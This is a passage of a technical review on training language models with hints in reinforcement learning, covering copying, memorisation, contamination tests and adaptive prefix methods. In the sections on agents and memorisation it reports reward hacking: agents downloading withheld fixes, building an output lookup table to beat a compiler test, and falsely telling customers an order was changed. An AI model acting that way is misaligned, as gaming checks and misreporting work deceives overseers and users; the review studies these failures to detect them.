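The pattern doesn't establish that the model is copying, because reward can jump without the model changing at all. Suppose a model solves 60% of the training problems half the time and never solves the other 40%. Its average reward is 0.30. If hints let it solve the second set 90% of the time, and those rollouts replace the failed ones, the average is 0.66 before the first update. Any later climb could come from copying, from getting better at finishing partial solutions, or from ordinary progress on problems of middling difficulty. The stall also has several possible causes. Wang and colleagues blame shortcut learning in one place and unstable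 updates, which their affinity measure is meant to detect, in another. Logging the rewards of plain and hinted rollouts separately at least removes the confusion caused by the initial jump.

They also compared the entropy of the rollouts under several methods, including BREAD, which guides the model with solution prefixes.

| Method | Guided rollouts | Plain rollouts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 0.143 | 0.143 |
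| BREAD | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.162 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.188 | 0.198 | 0.193 |

Rollouts that continued from a partial solution had an entropy of 0.128, against 0.188 for rollouts with an abstract hint. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that explicit solution content holds the model to a fixed path. That is probably right, but a prefix is meant to do this. Once the method is set, fewer decisions remain, so even a model that understood the method perfectly would have low entropy from there on. Rollouts without a hint or prefix are more informative about lasting effects, and in those BREAD's entropy was higher than GRPO's. So the prefixes narrowed what the model wrote while it could see them, but there is no sign that this effect lasted once they were removed.

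The results by difficulty are less favorable to partial solutions. MATH 500 sorts its problems into five levels. On the two easiest, every method exceeded 92% and BREAD was slightly ahead. On level 5, the hardest, where help should matter most, GRPO and BREAD both scored 58.2%, while Wang and colleagues' method scored 66.4%. There are 134 problems at that level, so the difference is 89 correct answers against 78. If the two results were independent, that would be about 1.4 standard errors, which is only suggestive. The 66.4% also comes from the full method, which changes the update rule as well as the kind of hint.

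BREAD may have had few chances to help in this experiment, because Wang and colleagues kept only problems that a much larger model always solved. That filter removes many of the hard problems that a prefix is meant to make solvable.

The table of main results compares GRPO, BREAD and LUFFY on three models. LUFFY adds a complete outside solution to each group. The maths columns average four benchmarks, and the columns for other subjects average three tests largely unrelated to the training data.

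| Model | Maths: GRPO | Maths: BREAD | Maths: LUFFY | Other: GRPO | Other: BREAD | Other: LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9 | 39.9 | 40.8 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.0 | 30.4 | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 41.9 |

BREAD never falls below GRPO. Its four maths scores with Qwen2.5-7B average 40.1, so the printed average of 39.9 looks like a mistake, but either figure is effectively a tie with GRPO. On MATH 500, BREAD scores 77.4% and GRPO 76.8%, a difference of three correct answers. If BREAD's accuracy stalled, it did so at about the level that training without hints reached.

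On this evidence, partial solutions brought little benefit and no visible damage in maths. That is a much weaker criticism than the one against the bare answer, though both are often called "answer hints". The small differences in the table don't deserve much weight either, because LUFFY's average with Qwen2.5-7B rose by 2.7 points between the first and revised versions of the paper, more than any gap between GRPO and the two other methods in the maths columns.

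### Copying in agents

It is hard to prove that a model copied the answer to a maths problem, because a correct derivation ends in the same number. Copying is easier to prove in agent tasks, where the model acts step by step. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) gave models records of successful runs in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. A typical task is to put a pepper shaker on a countertop, and the model issues one command per turn.

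When the prompt included a bare list of the successful run's actions, 71 to 89% of the actions the models took appeared word for word in the list. Some overlap would occur without copying, because the commands are short and formulaic and there may be only one sensible way to do a task. But when the record also included the simulator's replies, the models opened with the record's last action in 52 to 97% of rollouts, which is hard to explain except by copying. For example, they tried to put the pepper shaker on the countertop before picking it up, and the simulator replied that nothing had happened.

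These figures describe what models do while they can see the hint, not what they retain after training. With the right update, a model can still learn a great deal from a hint that encourages heavy copying. Zou and colleagues trained by self-distillation instead of hinted GRPO. The model first attempts the task without the hint. The same model, now with the hint in its prompt, then assigns a probability to every token of that attempt, and training moves the unhinted probabilities towards the hinted ones. The model gains nothing by copying because it makes every attempt without the hint. Using action lists from a strong outside model as hints, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 10.4% to 71.7% on new tasks without hints. With records that included the simulator's replies, it reached 86.9%.

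To isolate copying, Zou and colleagues used a variant of the simulator in which finishing the task reveals a key and the score depends only on submitting the right one, just as a maths checker grades only the final answer. With only the key in the prompt, the untrained model succeeded 98.1% of the time. Training on that hint did not change its performance without the hint at all. They then put a complete record of the task in the hint, followed by either the right key or a decoy. Using the decoy changed success by 25 points while the hint was visible, but made almost no difference to what the model learned. Replacing the record with one from a different task, while keeping the right key, nearly halved performance after training, to 45.0%. The model learned from the part of the hint that it could imitate in its own attempts, and the key affected success only while it was visible.

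Hinted GRPO would probably leave the model worse than it started. Those 98.1% of successes would all count as correct rollouts, and training would reinforce them in any group that also contained a failure.

Whether copying earns reward depends on what the checker accepts. In τ²-retail, a simulated customer-service test, agents have to change an order database. As a hint, Zou and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model a record that included another model's commentary on its own actions. In 33% of episodes the model called no tools, and it often just told the customer that the exchange had gone through, quoting order numbers and refund amounts from the hint. The checker inspects the database, which hadn't changed, so these episodes scored zero and a reward-based method would have discouraged them. In a maths problem only the final number can be checked, so a copied answer would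 pass.

Trainers can also reveal answers by accident, including to models much larger than those in most hint experiments. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 task environments and audited the environments during the run. They found that 60 had been returning some form of the reference answer to the model, usually in feedback, error messages or metadata attached to a tool's output. One set of programming tasks listed every hidden test by name after each failed submission.

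Using such leaks can raise the reward substantially. In another set of programming tasks, the developers deleted the part of the project's history that contained the official fix. A later audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions the model downloaded the project or the fix from the internet instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. An algorithm that compares rollouts by score would favour the download, just as it favours a copied answer in a group of rollouts on a maths problem.

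### Memorisation is mostly an inference

Wang and colleagues say that answer-level hints lead models to memorise surface patterns, but they infer this from test scores. They report no comparison between a model's performance on training problems and on altered versions of the same problems, which would show whether the model had memorised solutions or learned a method.

LUFFY could help isolate the effect of imitating outside solutions, because it shows the model no hint to copy or come to depend on. With all three models, LUFFY scored 1.2 to 2.3 points below GRPO on the tests outside maths. Memorising solutions could cause this gap, but so could a more general shift towards the style of the maths solutions at the expense of other subjects.

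There is also some evidence that models of this size don't memorise solutions easily. After Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on full solutions, it still solved only 2.0% of the same hard problems. A model that could recall the solutions should have solved far more.

In Zarov and colleagues' audit, a careless test missed memorisation, although the answers were stored in a program and not in the model's parameters. Agents had to write a C compiler, which was scored on a set of programs they could see. One agent ran those programs through an existing compiler and built a table of the outputs. To guard against this, the environment renamed the variables and changed the spacing in each program before scoring. The agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. After deeper changes, such as writing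 constants in a different form and adding redundant brackets, the table failed to match 98.6% of the time.

Rewording a maths problem or renaming the people in it leaves the answer the same, so a model that has memorised the answer may still recognise the problem and pass. A test that changes the quantities, so that the old answer becomes wrong, is much harder to pass from memory.

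## Test whether the model depends on the hint

A practitioner can test for dependence on the hint in stages, from a quick comparison with and without the hint to full evaluations on new problems. Each test can miss some dependence, and most need a control model that never trained on hints.

### Remove the hint, and do the same for a control model

The quickest test is to give the trained model the same problems with and without their hints. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) ran this test on two Qwen3 base models that they had trained with QuestA, using the first half of each solution as the hint. On the training problems, removing the hints lowered pass@8 by 27.34 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10.83 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the models had come to rely heavily on the hints.

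But any model that can use a helpful hint will do worse without it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested models they had not trained on hints, and accuracy rose smoothly as the prompt revealed more of the solution. This ordinary gap can be large. According to counts that Li and colleagues published for QuestA, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, before its training with hints, solved 85.4% of 26,000 problems at least once in 8 attempts without a hint, and 99.5% with half of the written solution. That 14.1-point gap is larger than the one Le and colleagues found for their trained 4-billion-parameter model, though the models and problems differ.

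The right control is therefore to measure the same gap in the untrained model and in a model trained with plain GRPO on the same problems. Le and colleagues report neither, but they do report the gap for a second way of training with hints, in which half of the rollouts for each problem came from the plain prompt. That gap was 21.33 points for the smaller model and 8.13 for the larger. So at least 6.0 and 2.7 points of the original gaps depended on how the models were trained, while the rest might appear in any model.

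Even with both controls, the gap doesn't show whether the hints did harm. Consider some invented success rates:

| Model | Without hint | With hint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Plain GRPO | 50% | 68% | 18 |
| Trained with hints, outcome A | 52% | 80% | 28 |
| Trained with hints, outcome B | 42% | 70% | 28 |

Outcomes A and B have the same gap, 10 points wider than under GRPO. In outcome A, the model has become better at using hints, and when neither model gets hints, it also does slightly better than the GRPO model. In outcome B, it has learned much less than the GRPO model about solving problems without hints. A report should therefore give every model's success rates with and without hints, not only the difference.

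A small gap can also be misleading, because some models can't use the hint at all. Most of the small models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested on GSM8K scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained the whole worked solution except the final answer. Hints can even lower a model's score. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested models before training on tool-calling tasks, using records of a stronger model's successful runs as hints. Some of these hints lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a travel-planning task. If a model like this does better with hints after training, it has learned to use them during training, but testing only the trained model would not show this.

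Memorisation also produces a small gap, so it helps to run the test on held-out problems with reference solutions too.

### Measure hint reliance

Counting successes shows how much a hint helps, but not how much it changes what the model writes. Hint reliance, which Xia and colleagues introduced with HiLL, measures this from the probabilities of the rollouts themselves. Let $P_h(\tau)$ be the probability that the model writes the complete rollout $\tau$ when the hint is in the prompt, and $P(\tau)$ the probability that it writes the same text without the hint. The reliance of that rollout is

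$$\rho(\tau) = \log P_h(\tau) - \log P(\tau).$$

A value of 0 means the rollout is equally probable with or without the hint, and a value of 2.3 means the hint makes it ten times as probable. The reliance of a hint, $\rho_c$, is the average of $\rho(\tau)$ over the correct rollouts that the model samples with the hint. Xia and colleagues contrast a suggestion to factor an expression with a hint that gives the factors. The model might have thought of factoring by itself, so the suggestion should produce lower reliance.

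They also prove that reliance limits how bad the model can be without the hint. Let $p_h$ be its success rate with the hint and $p$ its success rate without it, both above zero. For any correct rollout, the definition of conditional probability gives

$$P_h(\tau) = p_h\,P_h(\tau \mid \text{correct}), \qquad P(\tau) = p\,P(\tau \mid \text{correct}).$$

Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

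$$\rho(\tau) = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + \log\frac{P_h(\tau \mid \text{correct})}{P(\tau \mid \text{correct})}.$$

Now average over the correct rollouts sampled with the hint. The success rates don't vary between rollouts, so their term stays the same. The average of the other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the model's correct solutions with the hint to its correct solutions without it. The identity is therefore

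$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D.$$

$D$ is never negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

$$-D = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\tau \mid \text{correct})}{P_h(\tau \mid \text{correct})}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{P(\tau \mid \text{correct})}{P_h(\tau \mid \text{correct})}\right] \le \log 1 = 0,$$

where both averages are over correct rollouts sampled with the hint. It follows that $\rho_c \ge \log(p_h/p)$, and rearranging gives the bound:

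$$p \ge p_h\,e^{-\rho_c}.$$

Suppose a hint raises the success rate on a problem from 0.001 to 0.5. The hint's reliance must then be at least $\ln(0.5/0.001) = \ln 500 \approx 6.2$, however well the trainer words it. If the unaided success rate were 0.05, the minimum would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. A hint that makes a nearly hopeless problem solvable therefore cannot have low reliance, so judging hints by reliance penalizes them on the problems that need them most. It makes more sense to compare the reliance of hints for the same problem than across problems of different difficulty.

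The bound also describes only the current model. If reliance is low and $p_h$ is high, the model can already solve the problem fairly often without the hint. The bound does not show that an update on the hinted prompt will raise $p$, which is what a trainer wants to know. Evidence for transfer has to come from training experiments, even though Xia and colleagues call this a transfer bound.

High reliance doesn't prove dependence either, since $D$ includes differences in wording. A hint might leave the success rate at 0.5 but make every correct rollout begin with "Given the hint", a phrase that begins only 1 in 1,000 correct rollouts when the hint is absent. If the solutions are otherwise the same, $D$ and the reliance are both $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. The bound then guarantees an unaided success rate of only 0.0005, although the true rate is 0.5. Xia and colleagues saw a milder form of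 this when they introduced the hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you". The model referred to the hint in its answer, which raised reliance, so they appended the hint without an introduction.

In practice, they divide each rollout's reliance by its length in tokens, so that long rollouts don't get high scores just for being long. The bound no longer holds for this per-token value. In the example with a reliance of 6.2, rollouts of 500 tokens would have a reliance of about 0.012 per token. Putting that number into the bound would give an unaided success rate of at least 0.49, although the true rate is 0.001.

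Dividing by length can also hide copying. Suppose a hint raises the probability of a one-token answer at the end of a 1,000-token rollout from 0.001 to almost 1 and doesn't affect the other tokens. The total reliance is 6.9, but the average per token is only 0.007. The total and the largest values for individual tokens are therefore worth recording along with the average. This only requires scoring the existing rollouts under both prompts.

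A rising average can still be a warning sign within a single run. When Xia and colleagues rewarded their hint writer only for hints that produced mixed groups, reliance per token rose steadily during training.

### Search the hints and the outputs

A text search can find some leaked answers before training starts. Van Adrichem and colleagues needed solutions that stopped just short of the answer, so they had one model write correct solutions and then had a model rewrite each one without the answer. They searched the rewritten solutions for the answer string and inspected the matches. The problems came from AIME and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions in many subjects.

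| Source of problems | Solutions searched | Contained the answer string | Actually stated the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 600 | 19 | 4 |
| HLE | 1,760 | 158 | 2 |

Only 6 of the 177 matches were real leaks. In most of the others, the string was a quantity in the problem, an intermediate value or part of a larger number. In some solutions, it was the value just before the final step, which van Adrichem and colleagues also count as incidental. That seems too lenient, since a model given this value may have almost nothing left to do.

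The search finds the answer only in the exact form searched for. For the ball problem, a search for 14.35% would miss 0.1435 and the expression 288/2,007, from which the model can calculate the answer. Masking has the same weakness. Van Adrichem and colleagues masked the answer wherever it appeared in the GSM8K hints, but a model can often restore a masked number from the calculation next to it.

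A hint can pass the search and still leave the model only a trivial step. In an example from Le and colleagues' appendix, the task is to find how many "magic numbers" are below 130. Half of the reference solution lists them all: 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 25, 50, 100 and 125. The model only has to count them to get the answer, 9, a digit that appears nowhere in the hint.

However, the search would have caught a leak in a hint that Xia and colleagues print as an example of conceptual guidance. The problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The answer is 25. Their hint writer had instructions not to reveal the answer, but the end of its hint contains the phrase "a result just above 25".

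After training, researchers can similarly search the model's unaided outputs for references to material that isn't in the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, did this for self-distillation, the method that Zou and colleagues used, with reference solutions as the hints. One trained model justified its work by appealing to a reference solution that wasn't in its prompt. To count such cases, Zhang applied fixed rules to 5,000 responses from each checkpoint. The rules flag references to unavailable solutions, unexplained certainty about the answer and other signs of outside information.

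At the end of training, the standard method had 23 flagged responses and Zhang's alternative, which limits how much the full solution influences the target, had 18. Zhang reports this as a 21.7% reduction, but a difference of five responses could easily be due to chance. The averages over 21 checkpoints, 12.95 and 7.52 flagged responses, are better evidence of a difference, although checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

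The rules flagged 0.46% and 0.36% of the two methods' responses at the final checkpoint. Removing every flagged response would change accuracy by less than half a point, so the flagged shortcuts can't explain the 3.6-point difference between the methods on MATH 500. But the rules may miss many cases. *Thought Branches* found that a hint can shape reasoning that never mentions it, and a word search would miss such reasoning.

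Penaloza and colleagues also found telltale words while training models of up to 8 billion parameters to use tools. A few tokens referring to the hidden information, including "hint", had very different probabilities with and without that information. They added a penalty for using these tokens often, but it made little difference to final performance. The words may have been a harmless side effect, or the penalty may have removed them and left the dependence in place. A trainer who penalises certain words can no longer use their absence as evidence that the model does not depend on the hint.

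### Test without hints on new problems

The most important test is still the comparison with plain GRPO on new problems, without hints. Le and colleagues report pass@8 for both methods:

| Test | GRPO, 1.7B | QuestA, 1.7B | GRPO, 4B | QuestA, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 56.1 | 56.3 | 71.7 | 73.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.1 | 51.0 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.4 | 17.3 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 14.7 | 32.4 | 29.3 |
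| Minerva | 49.0 | 47.7 | 60.4 | 58.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.1 | 69.8 | 73.4 | 75.7 |

On the four competition benchmarks, QuestA averaged 0.8 points below GRPO for the smaller model and 0.7 below for the larger one. Both methods beat the untrained models by at least 3 points. Although the QuestA models lost up to 27 points on their training problems without hints, they were nearly as good as the GRPO models on new problems. The hints brought no overall benefit in maths here, but the large drop did not mean they had badly damaged unaided reasoning.

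The individual differences are hard to interpret. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the smaller model's 4.1-point deficit is little more than one problem. The paper describes estimating pass@8 from eight attempts. Each problem would then count as either solved or unsolved, and every AIME score would be a multiple of 3.33. The printed scores aren't multiples of 3.33, so the procedure must have differed from this description.

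Guessing also inflates pass@8 on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. Eight random guesses include the right option about 90% of the time, since $1-0.75^8 \approx 0.90$. QuestA's 8.7-point gain with the smaller model could come from better knowledge of science or just from more varied wrong answers. Average accuracy over single attempts would be more informative.

Average accuracy and pass@k can disagree even on open-ended questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on HLE by both measures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the rankings fell from 0.62 at $k=5$ to 0.05 at $k=50$. Reporting both measures lets readers tell whether the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve or can now solve a wider range of problems.

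Xia and colleagues evaluated their models every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average accuracy. If the same benchmarks are used to choose the checkpoint and report the final results, some of the reported gain may be luck. It is safer to choose the checkpoint on a separate set of problems and run the final tests once.

Tests in other subjects can reveal damage that doesn't show up in maths scores, but they also need the GRPO control. Penaloza and colleagues trained models on customer-service tasks and tested them on seven sets of search questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning without hidden information consistently left the models worse at those questions than before training. A trainer who saw a similar decline in a model trained with hints, and had no control to compare it with, could easily have blamed the hints.

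### Check whether the model has seen the test

New problems are useful only if the model has not seen them before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut off the ends of benchmark questions and asked models to continue. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, asking when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a question word for word when given its first 60%.

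| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given 60% of each MATH 500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen's rate was 2.0%. This is strong evidence that the Qwen2.5 models' original training data included many of the older test questions. The test is weaker when less of the question is cut off, because some endings are then easy to guess. Given 80% of each MATH 500 question, Llama reproduced 17.8% of the endings.

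Contamination can make training look more effective than it is. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, and its MATH 500 score still rose noticeably. Random rewards gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct little or no benefit. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, but random rewards did not reliably help, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse.

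The untrained Qwen model did much worse with questions in the official chat format than with questions in plain text. Training largely closed that gap, which accounts for part of the apparent gain. Researchers should therefore test an untrained control in both formats.

Training that rewards copying the hint could also raise scores on a contaminated benchmark, by adapting the model to the format or drawing out solutions it had already memorised. A GRPO control trained from the same starting model helps, because both models start with the same exposure to the test questions. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since the two kinds of training may draw out different amounts of memorised material. Many comparisons between hint methods use Qwen2.5 models and MATH 500, so differences of a point or two there deserve less trust than similar differences on newer problems or with Llama.

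Contamination can also distort a test that compares the model with and without hints. If the model memorised a training problem before reinforcement learning, it can solve that problem unaided and so appear not to need the hint. Using only problems that the model failed many times before reinforcement learning reduces this risk.

The cut-off questions could also help detect memorisation caused by the hints. A trainer could give the model the first 60% of each training problem before and after training, and count how often it produces the right answer. Counting right answers is better than counting how often the model completes the question, because GRPO trains the model on its rollouts and not on the wording of the prompt. If the count rises more after training with hints than after plain GRPO, the model has probably memorised answers.

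## Set the strength of the hint and withdraw it

Anyone who trains with solution prefixes has to decide how much of each solution to show and when to stop showing it. GRPO learns by comparing rollouts of the same problem, so it gets no signal if the prefix is so short that they all fail or so long that they all succeed. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length throughout training so that about half of the rollouts succeed, then removes the prefix near the end. The case for adjusting the length is fairly strong, but the case for removing the prefix is less clear, because some models have learned to solve problems without a prefix even though most of their training problems still had one.

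### Why aim for 50% success

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, and let $p = k/G$. If the trainer subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, each correct rollout gets an advantage of $1-p$. Together, the correct rollouts get

$$k(1-p) = G\,p(1-p),$$

and the wrong ones get the same total with a minus sign. This total is a rough measure of how strongly the group can move the model. Its slope, $G(1-2p)$, is zero at $p = 1/2$, where the total peaks. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the total to $G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks at the same point.

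| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Total positive advantage, undivided | Total after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| 2 or 6 | 1.5 | 3.46 |
| 3 or 5 | 1.875 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The peak is broad, so missing the target slightly should make little difference. A group with 2 correct rollouts still has 75% of the maximum without the division and 87% with it.

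Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, reach the same target by asking how much a single update can improve the model on one problem. They assume that the trainer also penalises the model for moving away from its previous behaviour, with a penalty of weight $\beta$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the success rate $p$, and let $F$ be the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. For small updates, the best one improves the objective by about $g^\top F^{-1} g / 2\beta$. The reward of one rollout is an unbiased estimate of $p$ with variance $p(1-p)$. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, a standard result in statistics, that variance is at least $g^\top F^{-1} g$. It follows that

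$$\text{improvement} \le \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta}.$$

This is an upper bound, and the actual improvement may be far smaller. The bound is highest at a 50% success rate, but that doesn't show that the model learns fastest there. Both arguments also concern the problem with its prefix included. Beliaev points out that succeeding half the time on the last few lines of a solution may teach the model less than succeeding half the time on the whole problem.

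### Is prefix length a smooth dial?

Beliaev treats prefix length as a continuous control on difficulty. In a test of five prefix lengths, with 4 rollouts per problem at each length, moving to the next longer prefix lowered the measured success rate in only about 6% of comparisons.

The average over many problems can rise smoothly even if accuracy on each problem jumps suddenly. *Reuse your FLOPs* plots five problems whose accuracy stays near zero until the prefix reaches a decisive idea, such as a lemma of Erdős, and then rises sharply. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in the QuestA data. Beliaev's 6% may also be a sign of jumps. If a problem's success rate rose evenly from 10% to 90% over the five lengths, it would appear to fall in about 14% of comparisons by chance, because estimates from 4 rollouts are noisy. The lower figure of 6% suggests that many problems stay near 0% or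 100% at most lengths and jump from one to the other.

Jumps are a problem for any method that uses one prefix length for the whole dataset. The average success rate could be exactly 50% because the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, in which case no group would provide a learning signal.

### AdaPrefix-GRPO step by step

Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, combines one shared prefix length with a small adjustment for each problem. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and about 6,800 hard problems from DeepMath-103K, a dataset with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, plus a few easy problems from GSM8K. The prefix goes at the start of the model's answer, and the trainer masks it out of the loss. Training then proceeds as follows:

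1. Sample 4 rollouts for each of 512 random problems with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the solution. Find the length at which the average success rate is 50%, and use it as the initial shared length $\rho$.
2. Sample 4 rollouts for every training problem at that length. The success rate is the estimate of the problem's difficulty.
3. Give each problem a prefix of length $\rho$ plus a fixed offset, which runs from -0.15 for the easiest problems to +0.15 for the hardest. If the result is below zero, use the plain prompt.
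4. Train with groups of 8. Every 10 steps, compute the success rate $s$ over all the rollouts since the last check, about 5,000 of them, and smooth it with earlier values.
5. Change $\rho$ to bring $s$ closer to 0.5.
6. In the last fifth of training, impose an upper limit on every prefix and lower it steadily to zero.

Step 5 uses the secant method, a standard way of finding where a curve reaches a given value:

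$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t + (0.5 - s_t)\,\frac{\rho_t - \rho_{t-1}}{s_t - s_{t-1}}.$$

The fraction estimates how much the prefix must change per unit change in the success rate. Suppose that shortening the shared prefix from 0.60 to 0.56 lowered the success rate from 0.62 to 0.58. The fraction is $-0.04/-0.04 = 1$, so the formula gives $0.56 + (0.50 - 0.58) \times 1 = 0.48$. Beliaev allows a change of at most 0.05 per update, so the new length is 0.51. The hardest problems now get 66% of their solutions and the easiest get 36%.

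The formula assumes that the success rate changed because the prefix did, but the model is also learning. If the prefix shrinks from 0.60 to 0.58 and success still rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the fraction is -1. The formula then lengthens the prefix back to 0.60, although success is already above the target. When two success rates are almost equal, Beliaev switches to bisection, the same halving search that BREAD uses. The switch happened in 4 of the 24 updates. An implementation should also switch to bisection whenever the fraction is negative.

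### What the feedback loop gained

The table compares methods trained with the same amount of computation. The hard problems are 1,000 DeepMath problems that Beliaev kept out of training, and no method had a prefix during testing. "Fixed prefixes" is a version of PrefixRL, the method from *Reuse your FLOPs*, that uses several unchanging prefix lengths for each problem. "Uniform decay" starts with a prefix containing 80% of each problem's solution and lowers that share to zero on a set schedule.

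| Method | New hard problems | MATH 500 | Average output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.8 | 57.8 | 6,200 |
| GRPO | 30.1 | 63.7 | 7,900 |
| Fixed prefixes | 36.2 | 65.4 | 8,000 |
| Uniform decay | 36.8 | 67.4 | 5,400 |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2 | 70.1 | 4,400 |

AdaPrefix-GRPO beat GRPO by 18.1 points on the hard problems (the paper's text gives 17.0, which doesn't match its tables). Its pass@16 on these problems was 56.3%, compared with 35.1% for GRPO. The gain was larger for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B (22.2 points) than for Qwen3-4B (9.2 points). It was 10.8 points for Qwen3.5-2B and 8.2 for Gemma 4 E4B, which is from a different model family.

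With equal computation, AdaPrefix-GRPO completed about 240 steps, or just over two passes through the data, while GRPO completed 112 steps, or one pass, because a prefix leaves less to generate. Beliaev also ran GRPO for 240 steps, using about twice the computation, and it still stayed far behind AdaPrefix-GRPO. Even 240 steps is short compared with the 3,440 steps of the plain GRPO run in *JustRL* that rivalled QuestA.

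The comparison also leaves out the calibration in steps 1 and 2, because several runs can share it. Those steps take about 39,000 rollouts, while the whole GRPO run had about 57,000. Sampling a token takes a quarter as much compute as sampling it and training on it, so if the calibration rollouts were as long as GRPO's, they would add roughly 17% to the compute for a single run.

Beliaev then varied the target success rate:

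| Target | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new hard problems | 41.9 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 43.8 |

The results fall in the order the theory predicts, but each has a margin of error of about 3 points, so any target between 37.5% and 62.5% may be equally good. Even the worst target beat fixed prefixes by more than 5 points. Adjusting the hint to the success rate therefore seems to matter more than the exact target. Fixed prefixes become too long as the model improves. Midway through training with them, the model always solved most problems but never solved some hard ones.

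The other parts of the method contributed less. Accuracy was 45.3% without the offsets and 44.8% without the final withdrawal. Adding the same withdrawal to fixed prefixes raised their accuracy from 35.9% to 38.7% in single runs. Withdrawal added about 3 points in both cases, which is close to the margin of error.

After training, the model also solved, in one attempt and without a prefix, about 17% of the problems that the untrained model had failed 16 times in a row. This is weaker evidence than the results on new problems, because the model had trained on these problems and may have memorised some answers, and because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time still has a 44% chance of failing it 16 times in a row. There is also no matching figure for GRPO. AdaPrefix-GRPO has only one author, who has not released the training code or the step-by-step data, and a gain this large needs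 to be replicated.

### Setting the length for one problem at a time

*Staying in the Sweet Spot*, by Li and colleagues, proposes SEELE, a method that chooses a hint length for each problem separately. It splits a problem's rollouts into several rounds, and the first round shows nearly the whole solution. After each round, SEELE fits a curve relating success to hint length and uses it to choose the length most likely to give 50% success in the next round. The curve comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to relate people's ability to their exam results. Its S shape has adjustable steepness, so it can represent a sudden jump in success. The final length becomes the starting point the next time the problem comes up.

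All the rounds share one set of advantages, so rollouts that had almost nothing left to solve can get most of the positive advantage. Suppose there are two rounds of 4 rollouts. All 4 succeed in the round that shows nearly the whole solution, and 2 succeed in the round with a shorter hint. The average reward is 0.75, so each success gets +0.25 and each failure gets -0.75. The round with the longer hint then gets two-thirds of the positive advantage. This imbalance should fade in later passes, when the search starts from a better length.

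Averaged over six maths benchmarks, SEELE beat GRPO by 11.8 points and the best earlier method that used reference solutions by 3.6. These gains don't isolate the effect of adjusting the hint's length, because SEELE also trains the model to imitate the hint. AdaPrefix-GRPO and PrefixRL mask the hint to avoid this imitation.

In *Mitigating Distribution Sharpening in Math RLVR*, Xie, Lin and Yang (2026) adjust hint length separately for each group of similar problems. They sort problems into 100 buckets by the length of the reference solution, because longer solutions usually belong to harder problems. In every bucket, the hint starts as the first 90% of the solution. Whenever the hinted problems in a bucket reach an average success rate of about 64%, the bucket's hints shrink by 5 percentage points, so buckets of easy problems lose their hints first.

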